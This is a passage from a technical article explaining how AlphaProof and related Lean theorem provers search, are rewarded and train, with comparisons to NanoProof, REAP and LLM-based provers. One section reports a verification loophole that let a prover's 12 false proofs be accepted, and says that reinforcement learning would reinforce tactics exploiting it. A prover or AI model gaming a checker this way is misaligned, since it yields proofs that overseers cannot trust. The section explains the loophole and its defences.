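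A short program can help with problem 1 by testing thousands of values of α. If α = 1, the sum for n = 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, so 1 fails. If α = 1/2, the sum for n = 2 is 0 + 1 = 1, so 1/2 fails too. If α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n, so 2 works. The values that pass suggest the correct answer, the even integers.

The tests cover only some values of α and n, so AlphaProof still had to prove this answer for all of them. It could also disprove wrong candidates, such as "all integers", which fails at α = 1. A bad guess therefore used up search time but could not lead to a false solution.

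Gemini guessed the right answers to problems 1, 2, 5 and 6. AlphaProof proved all of them except the answer to problem 5, which was in combinatorics.

A blank in a Lean statement also creates loopholes. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example 1 / 2 * 2 = ?. The answer is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for Lean's natural numbers, where division rounds down and 1 / 2 is 0. Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine the type of number, so the answer put in the blank can change the question. Wieser says the team protected its Olympiad statements against this.

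Another loophole is to fill the blank by repeating the question. Lean would accept a one-step proof that "the set of all α with this property is the set of all α with this property", but no contest judge would accept that as an answer. Lean doesn't check whether an answer is useful, so this judgment has to come from people or from a model that has learned how people answer such questions. *Conjecturing* (2025) argues that finding the answer is an essential but overlooked step in formal mathematics, especially for unsolved problems, where nobody can supply the answer in advance.

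### Variants of a hard problem

At the Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problems it was trying to solve. *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (Rute, 2024) gives some examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, who advised the project at Google DeepMind. A variant might state the problem only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

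Restrictions like these would turn problem 1 into problems of very different difficulty. Requiring α to be an integer, for example, makes it much easier than the original. Rounding down then changes nothing, so the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. For n = 2 this is 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even, and every even α works.

A bound gives a more useful variant. Suppose α has to be at least 0 and less than 2. The only solution is then α = 0. Every real number is an even integer 2k plus a number β in this range, and replacing β with 2k + β adds

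2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)

to the sum. The added amount is a multiple of n, so 2k + β is a solution exactly when β is. Once the prover can handle the bounded variant, this short argument extends the result to all real numbers.

The available descriptions do not identify the model that wrote the variants. Google DeepMind calls them "self-generated", and Tsoukalas and colleagues call them "AI-generated". The prover's own network probably did not write them, because it was trained to write tactics for a given proof state, not whole theorems. Gemini is the most plausible candidate, since DeepMind had already fine-tuned a version of it to write Lean statements.

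Whichever model produced the variants, it had to be able to pick out useful changes to a problem, at least roughly. Changing "a multiple of n" to "a multiple of n + 7" in problem 1 gives a legitimate statement, but probably one that doesn't help with the original. Mistakes matter little, however, because the variants were only for practice. AlphaProof still had to prove the original statement, which people had translated by hand.

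### What reaches the prover

AlphaProof's million source problems reflect what people have found worth asking. AlphaZero needed no such guidance, because the rules of chess define the only game it has to play. In mathematics, a program could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever without learning anything interesting. In the thread that Wieser opened in 2024, Andy Jiang contrasts AlphaProof's approach with a purer imitation of AlphaZero, in which a system would receive only Lean's existing code and start proving theorems from there.

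Gemini can make such choices too. For their work on integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini pick 500 that were interesting, not trivial and not famous. Eight dropped out after an update to Lean, leaving the 492. Gemini presumably learned from human writing what counts as interesting, much as it learned what mathematicians usually mean by a sentence and what a satisfying answer looks like.

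The prover receives the results of these judgments only as Lean statements. In the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the 2020 Olympiad problem about four real numbers has its English text above the Lean version, but the English is a comment, which Lean leaves out of the proof state. So the network's input is the conditions on a, b, c and d and the inequality to prove.

Names are a partial exception. The Lean version of a 2002 Putnam problem about five points on a sphere has two objects named `unit_sphere` and `hemi`, short for hemisphere. Renaming them x and y wouldn't change the theorem, but Lean displays the names in the proof state, and a network trained on mathematical English might get a hint from them.

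A statement also comes with no information about whether the translation is faithful, whether a candidate answer in it is right, whether it is a contest problem or a variant of one, or how hard it will be for the prover. During training, the only way to find out how hard it is for the prover is to have the prover try it.

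## How the prover searches and learns in Lean

For each attempt at a theorem, the prover gets a Lean statement and a limited amount of search. Kripner and Straka describe the full task for their prover, NanoProof, and Hubert and colleagues list AlphaProof's settings in their supplement. Together, the two sources show fairly precisely how AlphaProof works.

### The task as reinforcement learning

The prover receives a proof state as text and writes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a list of new states. In the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", `intro h` produces one new state, `constructor` produces two, and `exact hq` produces none because it proves the current goal.

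Each open goal in Lean is a blank in an unfinished proof. A tactic fills the blank with a piece of proof, and any blanks in that piece become the new goals. A proof of "q and p" is a proof of q paired with a proof of p, so the tactic `constructor` fills the blank with ⟨?, ?⟩, a pair with both halves missing. Then `exact hq` turns this into ⟨hq, ?⟩, and `exact hp` completes it as ⟨hq, hp⟩.

The prover works on each new state separately. The attempt succeeds when no goals remain and fails if the search runs out of its budget first. The tactics in a finished proof form a tree that branches wherever one of them left several goals.

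In NanoProof, the network's entire input is the text of the proof state and a marker for whether to output a tactic or a value. The input doesn't include earlier tactics, previous attempts or how much search is left.

### What the reward measures

NanoProof's reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics on the longest branch of the proof tree. For AlphaProof, the student presentation by Boulay and colleagues gives a reward of −1, presumably for each tactic. The two agree if AlphaProof adds up these rewards along the longest branch only. The notes in *AlphaProof Paper* suggest that it does, since according to them a split takes its value from its hardest part.

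The earlier proof about p and q has five tactics, but only four on its longest branch, because `exact hq` and `exact hp` are on different branches. Its reward is −4, whereas a reward based on total length would be −5. A slightly shorter proof leaves out `cases` and takes the two halves of h directly:

| Tactic | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p |
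| `constructor` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ q **and** h : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
| `exact h.2` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
| `exact h.1` | none |

This proof has four tactics in total and three on its longest branch, so its reward is −3, or −4 by total length.

Counting depth favors proofs that split early into independent parts. If a proof splits after its first tactic into two branches of five tactics each, it has 11 tactics but a depth of 6, so it earns a better reward than an unbranched proof with eight tactics.

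The reward also favors putting more work into each tactic. Lean accepts the whole proof about p and q as one tactic, `exact fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, for a reward of −1. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report this effect in training an open prover whose search is modeled on AlphaProof's. On 151 problems the prover could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, its average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2. Over the same period, the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. They think the prover did learn more direct proofs, with better intermediate claims, but that some proofs got shorter only because work moved from the search into the tactics.

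With a reward based on depth, the value function estimates how many tactics remain in a proof, which can differ a good deal from how much mathematics remains. AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 Olympiad inequality has only two tactics, but the first contains five separate calls to `linarith`, one of Lean's automatic procedures. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* describes ranking Lean proofs by the total processor time of their tactics instead, so packing several steps into one tactic gains little.

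### Choosing which tactic to follow

As in AlphaZero, each pass of the search follows the most promising line to an unexplored state, and the network's value estimate for that state updates the estimates along the path. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof grows the tree by generating tactics for the new state with the network, running them all in Lean, and adding the valid ones as branches.

At each state s, AlphaZero's search selects the action a with the highest score, which *Chess AI* (2021) writes as

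Q(s, a) + c(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value found after taking the action, and P(s, a) is its prior, the probability that the policy gives it. N(s) counts the visits to the state and N(s, a) the visits to the action. The second term is large for actions that the policy favors and the search has seldom tried. Its weight grows slowly with the number of visits:

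c(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init

AlphaProof uses this formula with a different first term. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, who adapted AlphaProof's search to the analysis of security protocols, explain that rewards in proof search have no lower limit, whereas a game of chess always ends between −1 and +1. AlphaProof therefore replaces Q(s, a) with

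γ^(−1 − V(s, a))

V(s, a) is the estimated reward from state s, including the reward for tactic a, and γ is 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1 and a score of 1. The score falls to 0.95 if the estimate is six tactics, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a state has two possible tactics, A and B, with equal priors. The search estimates that a proof through A needs six tactics and a proof through B needs eight, and it has sent 90% of its visits to A. With AlphaProof's settings, c_init = 0.001 and c_base = 3,200, the scores are:

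| Visits to the state | Visits to A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 and 10 | 0.953 | 0.947 | A |
| 10,000 | 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.959 | 1.003 | B |

Early in the search, the choice of tactic depends almost entirely on the estimated length of the proof. After thousands of visits without a proof, the search returns to the tactic it has neglected. Board-game programs usually explore much more from the start. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives settings of 2.5 and 19,652, which make c(s) about 80 times as large as AlphaProof's at 100 visits.

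An untried tactic has no value of its own, so Cosler and colleagues give it the value of the current state minus a penalty. AlphaProof's settings include such a penalty, set to 32. If AlphaProof works the same way, an untried tactic in a state with a value of −6 counts as if it needed 38 tactics, which lowers the first term from 0.95 to 0.69. The search then tends to follow one line quite far before trying alternatives.

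Another setting, a "prior temperature" of 200, affects how much the policy's probabilities count. REAP's search divides the logarithm of each tactic's probability by its own prior temperature, 150, which makes the priors nearly equal. If AlphaProof does the same, two tactics with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005 would get priors of 50.6% and 49.4%. The policy would then guide the search mainly by determining which tactics the network writes. In REAP, a tactic also gains weight each time the network writes it.

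The later prover described in *Aristotle* goes further and ignores the exact probabilities. Its search instead counts how often each tactic comes up among the samples, because the same step can often be written in several ways, each with only a share of the step's total probability.

### When a tactic leaves several goals

A tactic such as `constructor` creates an AND node, and the search has to prove every goal below it. For example, Kripner and Straka prove that, for natural numbers n and m, n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. They treat zero and nonzero values of each number separately, which leaves four goals. A prover that handles the whole list of goals as one state usually has to finish the first goal before it can start on the next. With an AND node, the search can work on the four goals in any order and keep what it has proved in one while it is still working on another.

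REAP splits goals in this way only if they share no undecided value. It keeps goals such as 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 together in one state until a tactic assigns a value to ?m, and can then split them.

Values pass upward differently through ordinary states and AND nodes. For an ordinary state, Cosler and colleagues average the network's first estimate with the results of later visits. If the network first estimated −8 and three visits through one tactic each gave −5, the new value is (−8 − 5 − 5 − 5) / 4 = −5.75. An AND node takes the lowest value among its unsolved goals. If its goals have values of −3 and −12, the node's value is −12, because the proof can be no shallower than its deepest branch.

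The HyperTree paper uses a different rule because each of its values is the probability that the prover can prove a goal. The probability for a split is the product of the probabilities for its goals, which assumes for simplicity that the goals are independent. Five goals with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59. Under AlphaProof's rule, five goals of depth 3 have the same value as one goal of depth 3, so the rule doesn't penalize a tactic for creating many small goals.

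At an AND node, the search also has to decide which goal to work on first. AlphaProof prefers the hardest. According to Cosler and colleagues, it gives all the goals equal priors and reverses the value term, which in REAP becomes

1 − γ^(−1 − V(s, a))

This is higher for goals that need longer proofs. The prover starts with the hardest goal because, if that goal turns out to be impossible, work on the easier ones would have been wasted. Aristotle's search also starts with the hardest goal.

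AlphaProof limits this preference by multiplying the exploration term at AND nodes by 64. In the earlier example, if the goals' estimated values stayed at −3 and −12, the harder goal would get about 60 of the first 100 visits and the easier one about 40. Without the multiplier, nearly all the visits would go to the harder goal.

Cosler and colleagues chose not to prioritize the hardest goal because their prover learns from parts of proofs as soon as it finishes them, and focusing on the hardest part delays that learning. Some splits in their field also need only one case to succeed, so it is best to try the easiest first. The search in the HyperTree paper descends into all the goals at once, so it doesn't have to choose between them, and any single pass can complete a proof.

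Aristotle's search can also abandon false goals early. For every state with a single goal, it also considers proving the goal's negation. For instance, if a tactic leaves the goal 3 < 2, the search can drop that tactic after quickly proving that 3 < 2 is false. AlphaProof's 50% disprove rate, by contrast, appears to apply to whole statements.

### Sampling more tactics

AlphaProof's network writes only six tactics at a time, whereas a chess program can list every legal move in a position. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021), several people who later developed AlphaProof had shown that an AlphaZero-style search can work with a small sample of the possible actions. They tested this on Go and on controlling simulated robots.

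AlphaProof runs one search for the whole theorem, so it may return to the same state thousands of times. If the first six tactics it sampled there don't include the right one, exploring those six further cannot help. AlphaProof therefore samples new tactics for a state as visits to it accumulate, which its developers call progressive sampling.

The idea comes from an older technique called progressive widening, which *A0C* (2018) traces to work by Rémi Coulom in 2007. A common version, as *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) gives it, limits the number of actions in a state to

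C × N^α

where N is the number of visits. AlphaProof's settings are C = 0.01 and α = 0.6, which give about 2.5 at 10,000 visits.

This limit probably applies to rounds of sampling, with six tactics in each, as it does in REAP. If so, AlphaProof samples a second round at 2,155 visits to a state and a third at 6,840, so it has sampled 18 tactics by 10,000 visits. If the limit applied to individual tactics, the search would need about 42,700 visits to a state before it could add a seventh to the six from the first round, but AlphaProof's searches in the main training run stopped at 16,000 simulations.

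The three provers use the same rule with quite different settings:

| Setting | AlphaProof | NanoProof | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics per round | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| α | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visits before a second round | 2,155 | 47 | 148 |
| γ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| c_base | 3,200 | 200 | 3,200 |
| Penalty for untried tactics | 32 | 16 | first term set to 0 |

NanoProof runs only 64 simulations per search in training, so with AlphaProof's value of C it would never sample a second round. Its smaller c_base also makes it explore sooner.

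The network sometimes writes the same tactic more than once, which left fewer distinct tactics to choose from at 32% of the states in one of Kripner and Straka's runs. They now limit how many of the six tactics can begin with the same token, which raised the share of problems solved by 2 percentage points in searches of 16 simulations.

Other tactics are valid but lead back to an earlier goal. For example, one might rewrite a + b as b + a, and the next might change it back. NanoProof rejects any tactic that produces a goal already on the current path, which ruled out 18% of otherwise valid tactics. Kripner and Straka present both measures as their own additions to AlphaProof's method.

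### What Lean's check guarantees

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so only real proofs should be rewarded. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* explains that Lean converts the tactics into a complete proof, called a proof term, which the kernel checks. If the kernel accepts it, the Lean statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, however strange the tactics look.

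The interface that accepted NanoProof's 12 false proofs skipped this check. In the example Kripner and Straka print, σ is a function on the real numbers with σ(x) = 5x − 12. The task is to prove that x = 47/24, given that σ(x + 1) equals the inverse function at x.

The statement is true. The condition is 5x − 7 = (x + 12) / 5, which gives 24x = 47. But NanoProof's four tactics do not prove it. When Lean processes the whole proof, it reports that it cannot fill one of the blanks. The interface had accepted the tactics because no goals were left at the end.

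The interface's developers corrected this in April 2025 by checking the entire unfinished proof after each tactic. This stopped the false proofs but caused the interface to reject some correct ones. Suppose a prover states an intermediate claim, then works separately on proving the claim and on using it. The interface does not pass results between these two branches, so each always has a blank where the other's work belongs, and the check fails even if both are correct.

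Kripner and Straka check only the piece that each tactic adds. If every piece fits its blank, the whole proof is correct. This is also faster, because it checks each piece only once. A 100-step proof that adds one piece per step needs 100 checks, whereas rechecking every piece after each step would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050.

REAP has a final check for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues warn that the search can mark a theorem as solved even though a tactic has postponed part of the work. REAP therefore reruns the chosen tactics from the original statement and submits the result to Lean's ordinary checks. It also blocks tactics that contain the placeholder `sorry`.

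Such a loophole is more serious in training than in a single search. If the training loop had accepted NanoProof's invalid proofs as data, the network would have become more likely to write tactics that exploit the loophole.

### Turning proofs into training data

A successful search produces a training example for every state in the proof. Each example contains the state, the tactic that worked there and the depth of the rest of the proof. The five-tactic proof about p and q gives these:

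| State | Tactic to learn | Value to learn |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p | `intro h` | −4 |
| h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p | `cases h` | −3 |
| hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p | `constructor` | −2 |
| hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q | `exact hq` | −1 |
| hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p | `exact hp` | −1 |

Training makes both the tactic and the value more probable in that state. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to reduce, for a state s with tactic a and value y, as

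L = −λ_P log π(a | s) − λ_V log p(y | s)

AlphaProof's training loss gives tactic prediction a weight λ_P of 1 and value prediction a weight λ_V of 0.001. The network therefore learns mostly from predicting tactics, and only a little from estimating how much of a proof remains.

AlphaProof keeps up to 60 million of the prover's state-tactic pairs in a replay buffer. In the main run, 10% of the training examples come from Mathlib and the rest come from this buffer. The run has a million training steps, and the network draws 60 million examples from the buffer in about 16,000 of them. Meanwhile, the matchmaker picks the next problems, the prover tries to prove or disprove them, and new pairs enter the buffer.

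AlphaZero, by contrast, learns from the visit counts of all its searches, including those in games it lost. The HyperTree paper compares a similar method with learning only from completed proofs. In Metamath, another formal language, a prover trained with the AlphaZero-like method solved 51.6% of the validation theorems, given eight attempts at each. Training on the shortest proof the search had found for each theorem raised this to 68.6%, while training on every proof it had found gave only 57.4%.

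A prover's first proof is often far from the shortest. One of NanoProof's proofs that

x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i)

took 30 tactics, most of them rearranging terms to little purpose. Kripner and Straka's software removes tactics one at a time and checks whether the proof still works. In this case three were enough, and the value for the starting state changed from −30 to −3. The software shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. This is another of NanoProof's additions.

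As the example also shows, the value function's targets come from proofs that the prover found, which may be much longer than the shortest possible proof. The correct estimate for the same theorem can therefore change as the prover improves.

NanoProof and REAP learn only from successful searches, so their value functions estimate how deep a proof will be if the prover finds one. They are not directly trained to recognize goals that the prover cannot prove. AlphaProof's replay buffer also consists of state-tactic pairs, which suggests that it too learns only from successful searches. The HyperTree prover also learns from failed searches, training its value function toward 0 for a goal where every tactic failed and toward 1 for a goal that it proved.

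Provers differ in how much they benefit from a value function. In the HyperTree experiments, removing it lowered the share of theorems solved from 57.4% to 52.2% on the Metamath test set and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a separate set of mathematical identities. When Wang and colleagues switched off REAP's value estimates during the search, the prover solved 193 of 244 competition problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one tactic longer on average.

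The two experiments are not equivalent, because REAP's network had already trained on proofs found using its value function. Even so, REAP's result suggests that a well-trained policy can find most proofs without good estimates of how much of the proof remains. Kripner and Straka point to another open prover, BFS-Prover, whose developers argue that a simpler search with no value function can outperform an AlphaZero-style one. That prover starts from a large pretrained model and doesn't split goals, so its result may not apply to AlphaProof.

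### Training on a single problem

After the main training run, AlphaProof can search for a proof with its weights fixed or keep training on variants of the problem, as it did at the 2024 Olympiad. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls this further training test-time reinforcement learning.

The loop is the same as in the main run, except the matchmaker chooses among variants of one problem, thousands of them according to the notes on Schrittwieser's post. As the network gets better at the easier variants, tactics it would rarely have written at first can become likely enough to appear among its six samples. The original problem may need these tactics.

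Hubert and colleagues list settings for up to 2.5 million training steps and a replay buffer of 20 million pairs. A quarter of the training examples come from older data, namely Mathlib pairs and samples from the main run. Including this much older data presumably keeps the network from losing general skills while it specializes.

In a forum discussion soon after the Olympiad, Rute and Josephson (2024) considered why a method that uses so much computation might be worthwhile. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, suggested that training allows results from one search to improve others. A long search with fixed weights can reuse results within its own tree, but it cannot improve the network's predictions elsewhere. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

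The supplement reports AlphaProof's results on two sets of problems, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the Putnam competition. It measures computation as the time one TPU, a specialized Google chip, would need to run. Of the four computing budgets, the two smaller ones cover only search, and the two larger ones also include test-time reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
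|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
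| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the solve rate on Olympiad number theory from 38.6% to 75.7%. More than half of the gain came from longer search alone. Putnam geometry is the only subject in which test-time training did worse than the longer search, but the difference may not mean much, since rates of 30% and 35% would fit a set of only 20 problems.

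These figures do not separate the effect of training from the effect of extra computation, because the smallest budget with test-time training is 100 times the largest without it. The best hint that training itself matters is in linear algebra, where 360 times as much search raised the solve rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but the two budgets with training raised it from 16.7% to 27.8% and then 38.9%. A fair test would run search alone for 50 TPU-days.

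The amount of compute this method needs limits where anyone can use it. Kripner and Straka put AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run at 80,000 TPU-days, so 160 problems at the largest budget, 500 TPU-days each, would use as much compute as the whole run. Combinatorics benefited least in absolute terms, and AlphaProof still failed on about four in five of the Olympiad's combinatorics problems at that budget.

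## How much general pretraining such a prover needs

The search and the training loop work with any network that writes useful tactics often enough to find some proofs. Many of the strongest provers start from a large language model. Proof search may need the model's broad knowledge, or the model may only be a convenient starting point. Experiments on this question began before AlphaProof.

### Web text, code and mathematics in GPT-f

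*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) compared several kinds of pretraining for GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for Metamath. Metamath has only one kind of proof step, which applies an earlier theorem after replacing its variables with expressions. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, GPT-f could use the rule that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The goal contains 3 + 2 and 5, but the network has to generate the expression that both are equal to, 4 + 1.

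Polu and Sutskever trained networks of two sizes on about 3 million steps from Metamath's library. Some networks started from random weights. Others had first trained on 260 billion tokens of web text, and some of these had then trained on 16 billion tokens of either code or a mix of code, mathematics papers and questions from a mathematics forum. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each network proved, with four searches per theorem.

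| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| Web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| Web text, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| Web text, then code and mathematics | 34.79% | 42.56% |

The networks with no pretraining still proved more than a quarter of the theorems, so pretraining helped but was not strictly necessary. It raised the share of theorems proved by 11 percentage points for the larger network and 6 for the smaller one. Without pretraining, making the network more than four times as large added less than 3 points.

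The networks without pretraining lacked data, and more training on the same proofs would probably not have closed the gap. They reached their best results on held-out data after about 18 passes over the Metamath proofs, and Polu and Sutskever stopped training there.

Ordinary web text accounted for 8 points of the larger network's 11-point gain. Polu and Sutskever think pretraining produces internal features that also help with formal reasoning. They consider that most of these features may be shallow and syntactic, but point out that code alone helped less than code and mathematics together. That comparison is weak evidence, since the difference for the larger network was one percentage point, or about ten theorems.

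The experiment also included no network trained on mathematics and code without web text, so it didn't test the recipe that AlphaProof's developers reportedly used.

### Getting more from the same proofs

Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in an earlier version of Lean, described in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*. Their network had 837 million parameters and was always pretrained first on general English text. It proved 46.0% of 3,071 held-out theorems when it was then pretrained on mathematics and code, compared with 40.4% without that second step.

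In both cases, the network also trained on exercises that software had extracted from Lean's complete proofs. In one exercise, the network had to supply a missing part of a proof, and in another it had to predict the statement that the missing part proves. These exercises helped more than the mathematical text did. A network with the mathematical pretraining but no exercises proved 32.2% of the theorems, and adding the full set of exercises raised this to 48.4%. The exercises required no new human proofs, because Lean's library already contained the information.

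So part of the benefit of pretraining may come from having more relevant data of any kind. But mathematical text still helped a network that was also trained on the exercises, so neither source replaced the other. Reinforcement learning also produces relevant data, on a much larger scale. Neither comparison shows whether the advantage of pretraining lasts through a long run of reinforcement learning.

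### When training data is plentiful

A test in geometry suggests that the advantage of pretraining can disappear. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained their networks on about 300 million theorems generated by a program from random diagrams. They compared two networks of about 3 billion parameters, one starting from random weights and the other from a Gemini model pretrained on mathematics. The pretrained network made better predictions at first, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry the two predicted equally well and solved about the same number of Olympiad problems.

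Pretraining did not raise the network's score, but it changed which extra points the network proposed adding to a diagram. AlphaGeometry 2 solved more problems when it combined proposals from differently trained networks.

Geometry is in some respects an easier case than Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 uses a small specialized language, and its symbolic engine makes the deductions. That engine alone solves 16 of the 50 test problems. A Lean prover, by contrast, has to recall theorems from across Mathlib and write many kinds of expressions. AlphaProof's main run processed billions of samples, which might be enough to erase an advantage from pretraining, but the geometry result doesn't prove that.

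### NanoProof

NanoProof comes closest to testing AlphaProof's design without a large general model. Kripner and Straka pretrained a randomly initialized network of 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code. They then fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, with another 29,000 held out for validation. These two stages took 16.3 hours on four GPUs. Reinforcement learning on 96,967 formal statements took another 45 hours on four GPUs of a different make.

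The results are for MiniF2F, a collection of 488 formal problems from mathematics contests and courses. Half are for validation, which developers can use to choose settings, and half are for the final test. Three separate runs of reinforcement learning averaged 51.3% on the validation half and differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The selected network solved 124 of the 244 test problems (50.8%), with 16 attempts at each and 512 simulations per attempt.

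HyperTree Proof Search, an older prover that also splits goals, reached 41.0% on the test half, but Kripner and Straka estimate that it used about 90 times as much computation as NanoProof. NanoProof's pretraining text was one thirtieth the size of AlphaProof's corpus, so a prover of this type can start from fairly little text.

Kripner and Straka also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code between pretraining and fine-tuning, and saw no improvement. This is not very surprising, since the addition was less than 1% of the pretraining text and the network was about to learn Lean from Mathlib anyway. The result is little evidence on whether additional general text would have helped. They report no run without the original 10 billion tokens, so how much pretraining contributed is unknown.

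"From scratch" here means only that the network's weights were random at the start. People wrote the pretraining text, Mathlib and the original contest problems. NVIDIA extracted the pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other language models translated many of the problems into Lean, and people translated a good number by hand. As with AlphaProof, general models helped produce the training data but supplied none of the weights.

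### How much less computation NanoProof used

Kripner and Straka put NanoProof's total at 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including the final test. Their estimate for AlphaProof is 2.4 × 10²⁵, but the ratio between the two figures depends on which operations are counted.

| Part of AlphaProof included | TPU-days | Multiple of NanoProof's total |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 302,010 | 63,000 |
| All stages except translating problems into Lean | 202,010 | 42,000 |
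| Main reinforcement learning run only | 80,000 | 17,000 |

The second row gives a fairer comparison than the first, because NanoProof used statements that others had already translated, and its total excludes the computation used to translate them. But the second row still includes 122,000 TPU-days for test-time training (500 for each of the 244 test problems), a stage NanoProof didn't have. By any of these measures, NanoProof used less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

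The total for AlphaProof includes only 10 TPU-days for what Kripner and Straka call base training, which is too little to cover AlphaProof's pretraining. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so even one pass of 300 billion tokens through the encoder alone would take about 27 TPU-days at the chip speed they assume. All the pretraining steps would take up to about 1,600 TPU-days. The 10 TPU-days may cover only fine-tuning.

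Correcting this would hardly change the ratios. Even 1,600 TPU-days is only 2% of the main reinforcement learning run, or perhaps 5% if the chips ran well below their top speed. AlphaProof's developers used far more computation to find and learn from proofs than to pretrain the network.

NanoProof is also a much weaker prover. Kripner and Straka say it does not reach the level needed for Olympiad or Putnam problems, and they tested it only on MiniF2F. They attribute its lower scores to a lack of computing resources. That is plausible, but a lack of pretraining could also lower the scores, and their results cannot separate the two effects.

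### Provers built on large language models

BFS-Prover-V2 also searches for proofs one tactic at a time, but its networks come from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of general and mathematical language models. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on proofs of about 3 million machine-translated problems. The smaller version solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems and the larger one 86.1%.

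The larger version reached 95.1% with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which breaks a theorem into intermediate claims for the prover to prove one at a time. If the prover gets stuck, Gemini receives the claims proved so far and writes a new plan. This added about 22 problems to the 210 the prover had solved alone. Gemini's general knowledge clearly helped, but it did not have to be in the prover's own network.

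Xin and colleagues also return to the pretrained model during training. When progress stalls, they have the current prover solve all its old problems again, often with shorter proofs. They discard its weights and train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on a selection of the new proofs. Scores drop at first but then pass their earlier peak. Xin and colleagues think the old network had been relying too heavily on certain kinds of tactics. If so, a pretrained model may be useful partly because it can still generate a wide range of tactics. But the procedure changes the data as well as the weights, so either change could explain the improvement.

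ByteDance's Seed-Prover relies more heavily on language than AlphaProof's prover, which receives only the proof state. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu et al., 2025) describes a model that reasons at length before writing complete Lean proofs, then revises them using Lean's error messages. It solved 99.6% of the MiniF2F test problems and 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems. In training, its input sometimes includes hints or proofs in ordinary language, or summaries of earlier attempts. A network that had seen only formal proofs could make little use of an explanation in English, so this method seems to need broad pretraining.

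Broad pretraining is not enough by itself, however. *MathAdv* (2026) reports results for successive versions of one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, all based on the same pretrained network:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 1.25% |
| After fine-tuning | 9.06% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.25% |
| With tree search added | 16.56% |

GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, solved 10.62% of the same problems, slightly fewer than the specialized prover solved even without tree search. General models have since become much better at Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 166-page manuscript that OpenAI released on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, another general model, to formalize and verify the argument in Lean in 17 hours. Large general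 models are now very effective at producing formal proofs, but this doesn't show that a search like AlphaProof's needs them.

### Why the scores do not isolate pretraining

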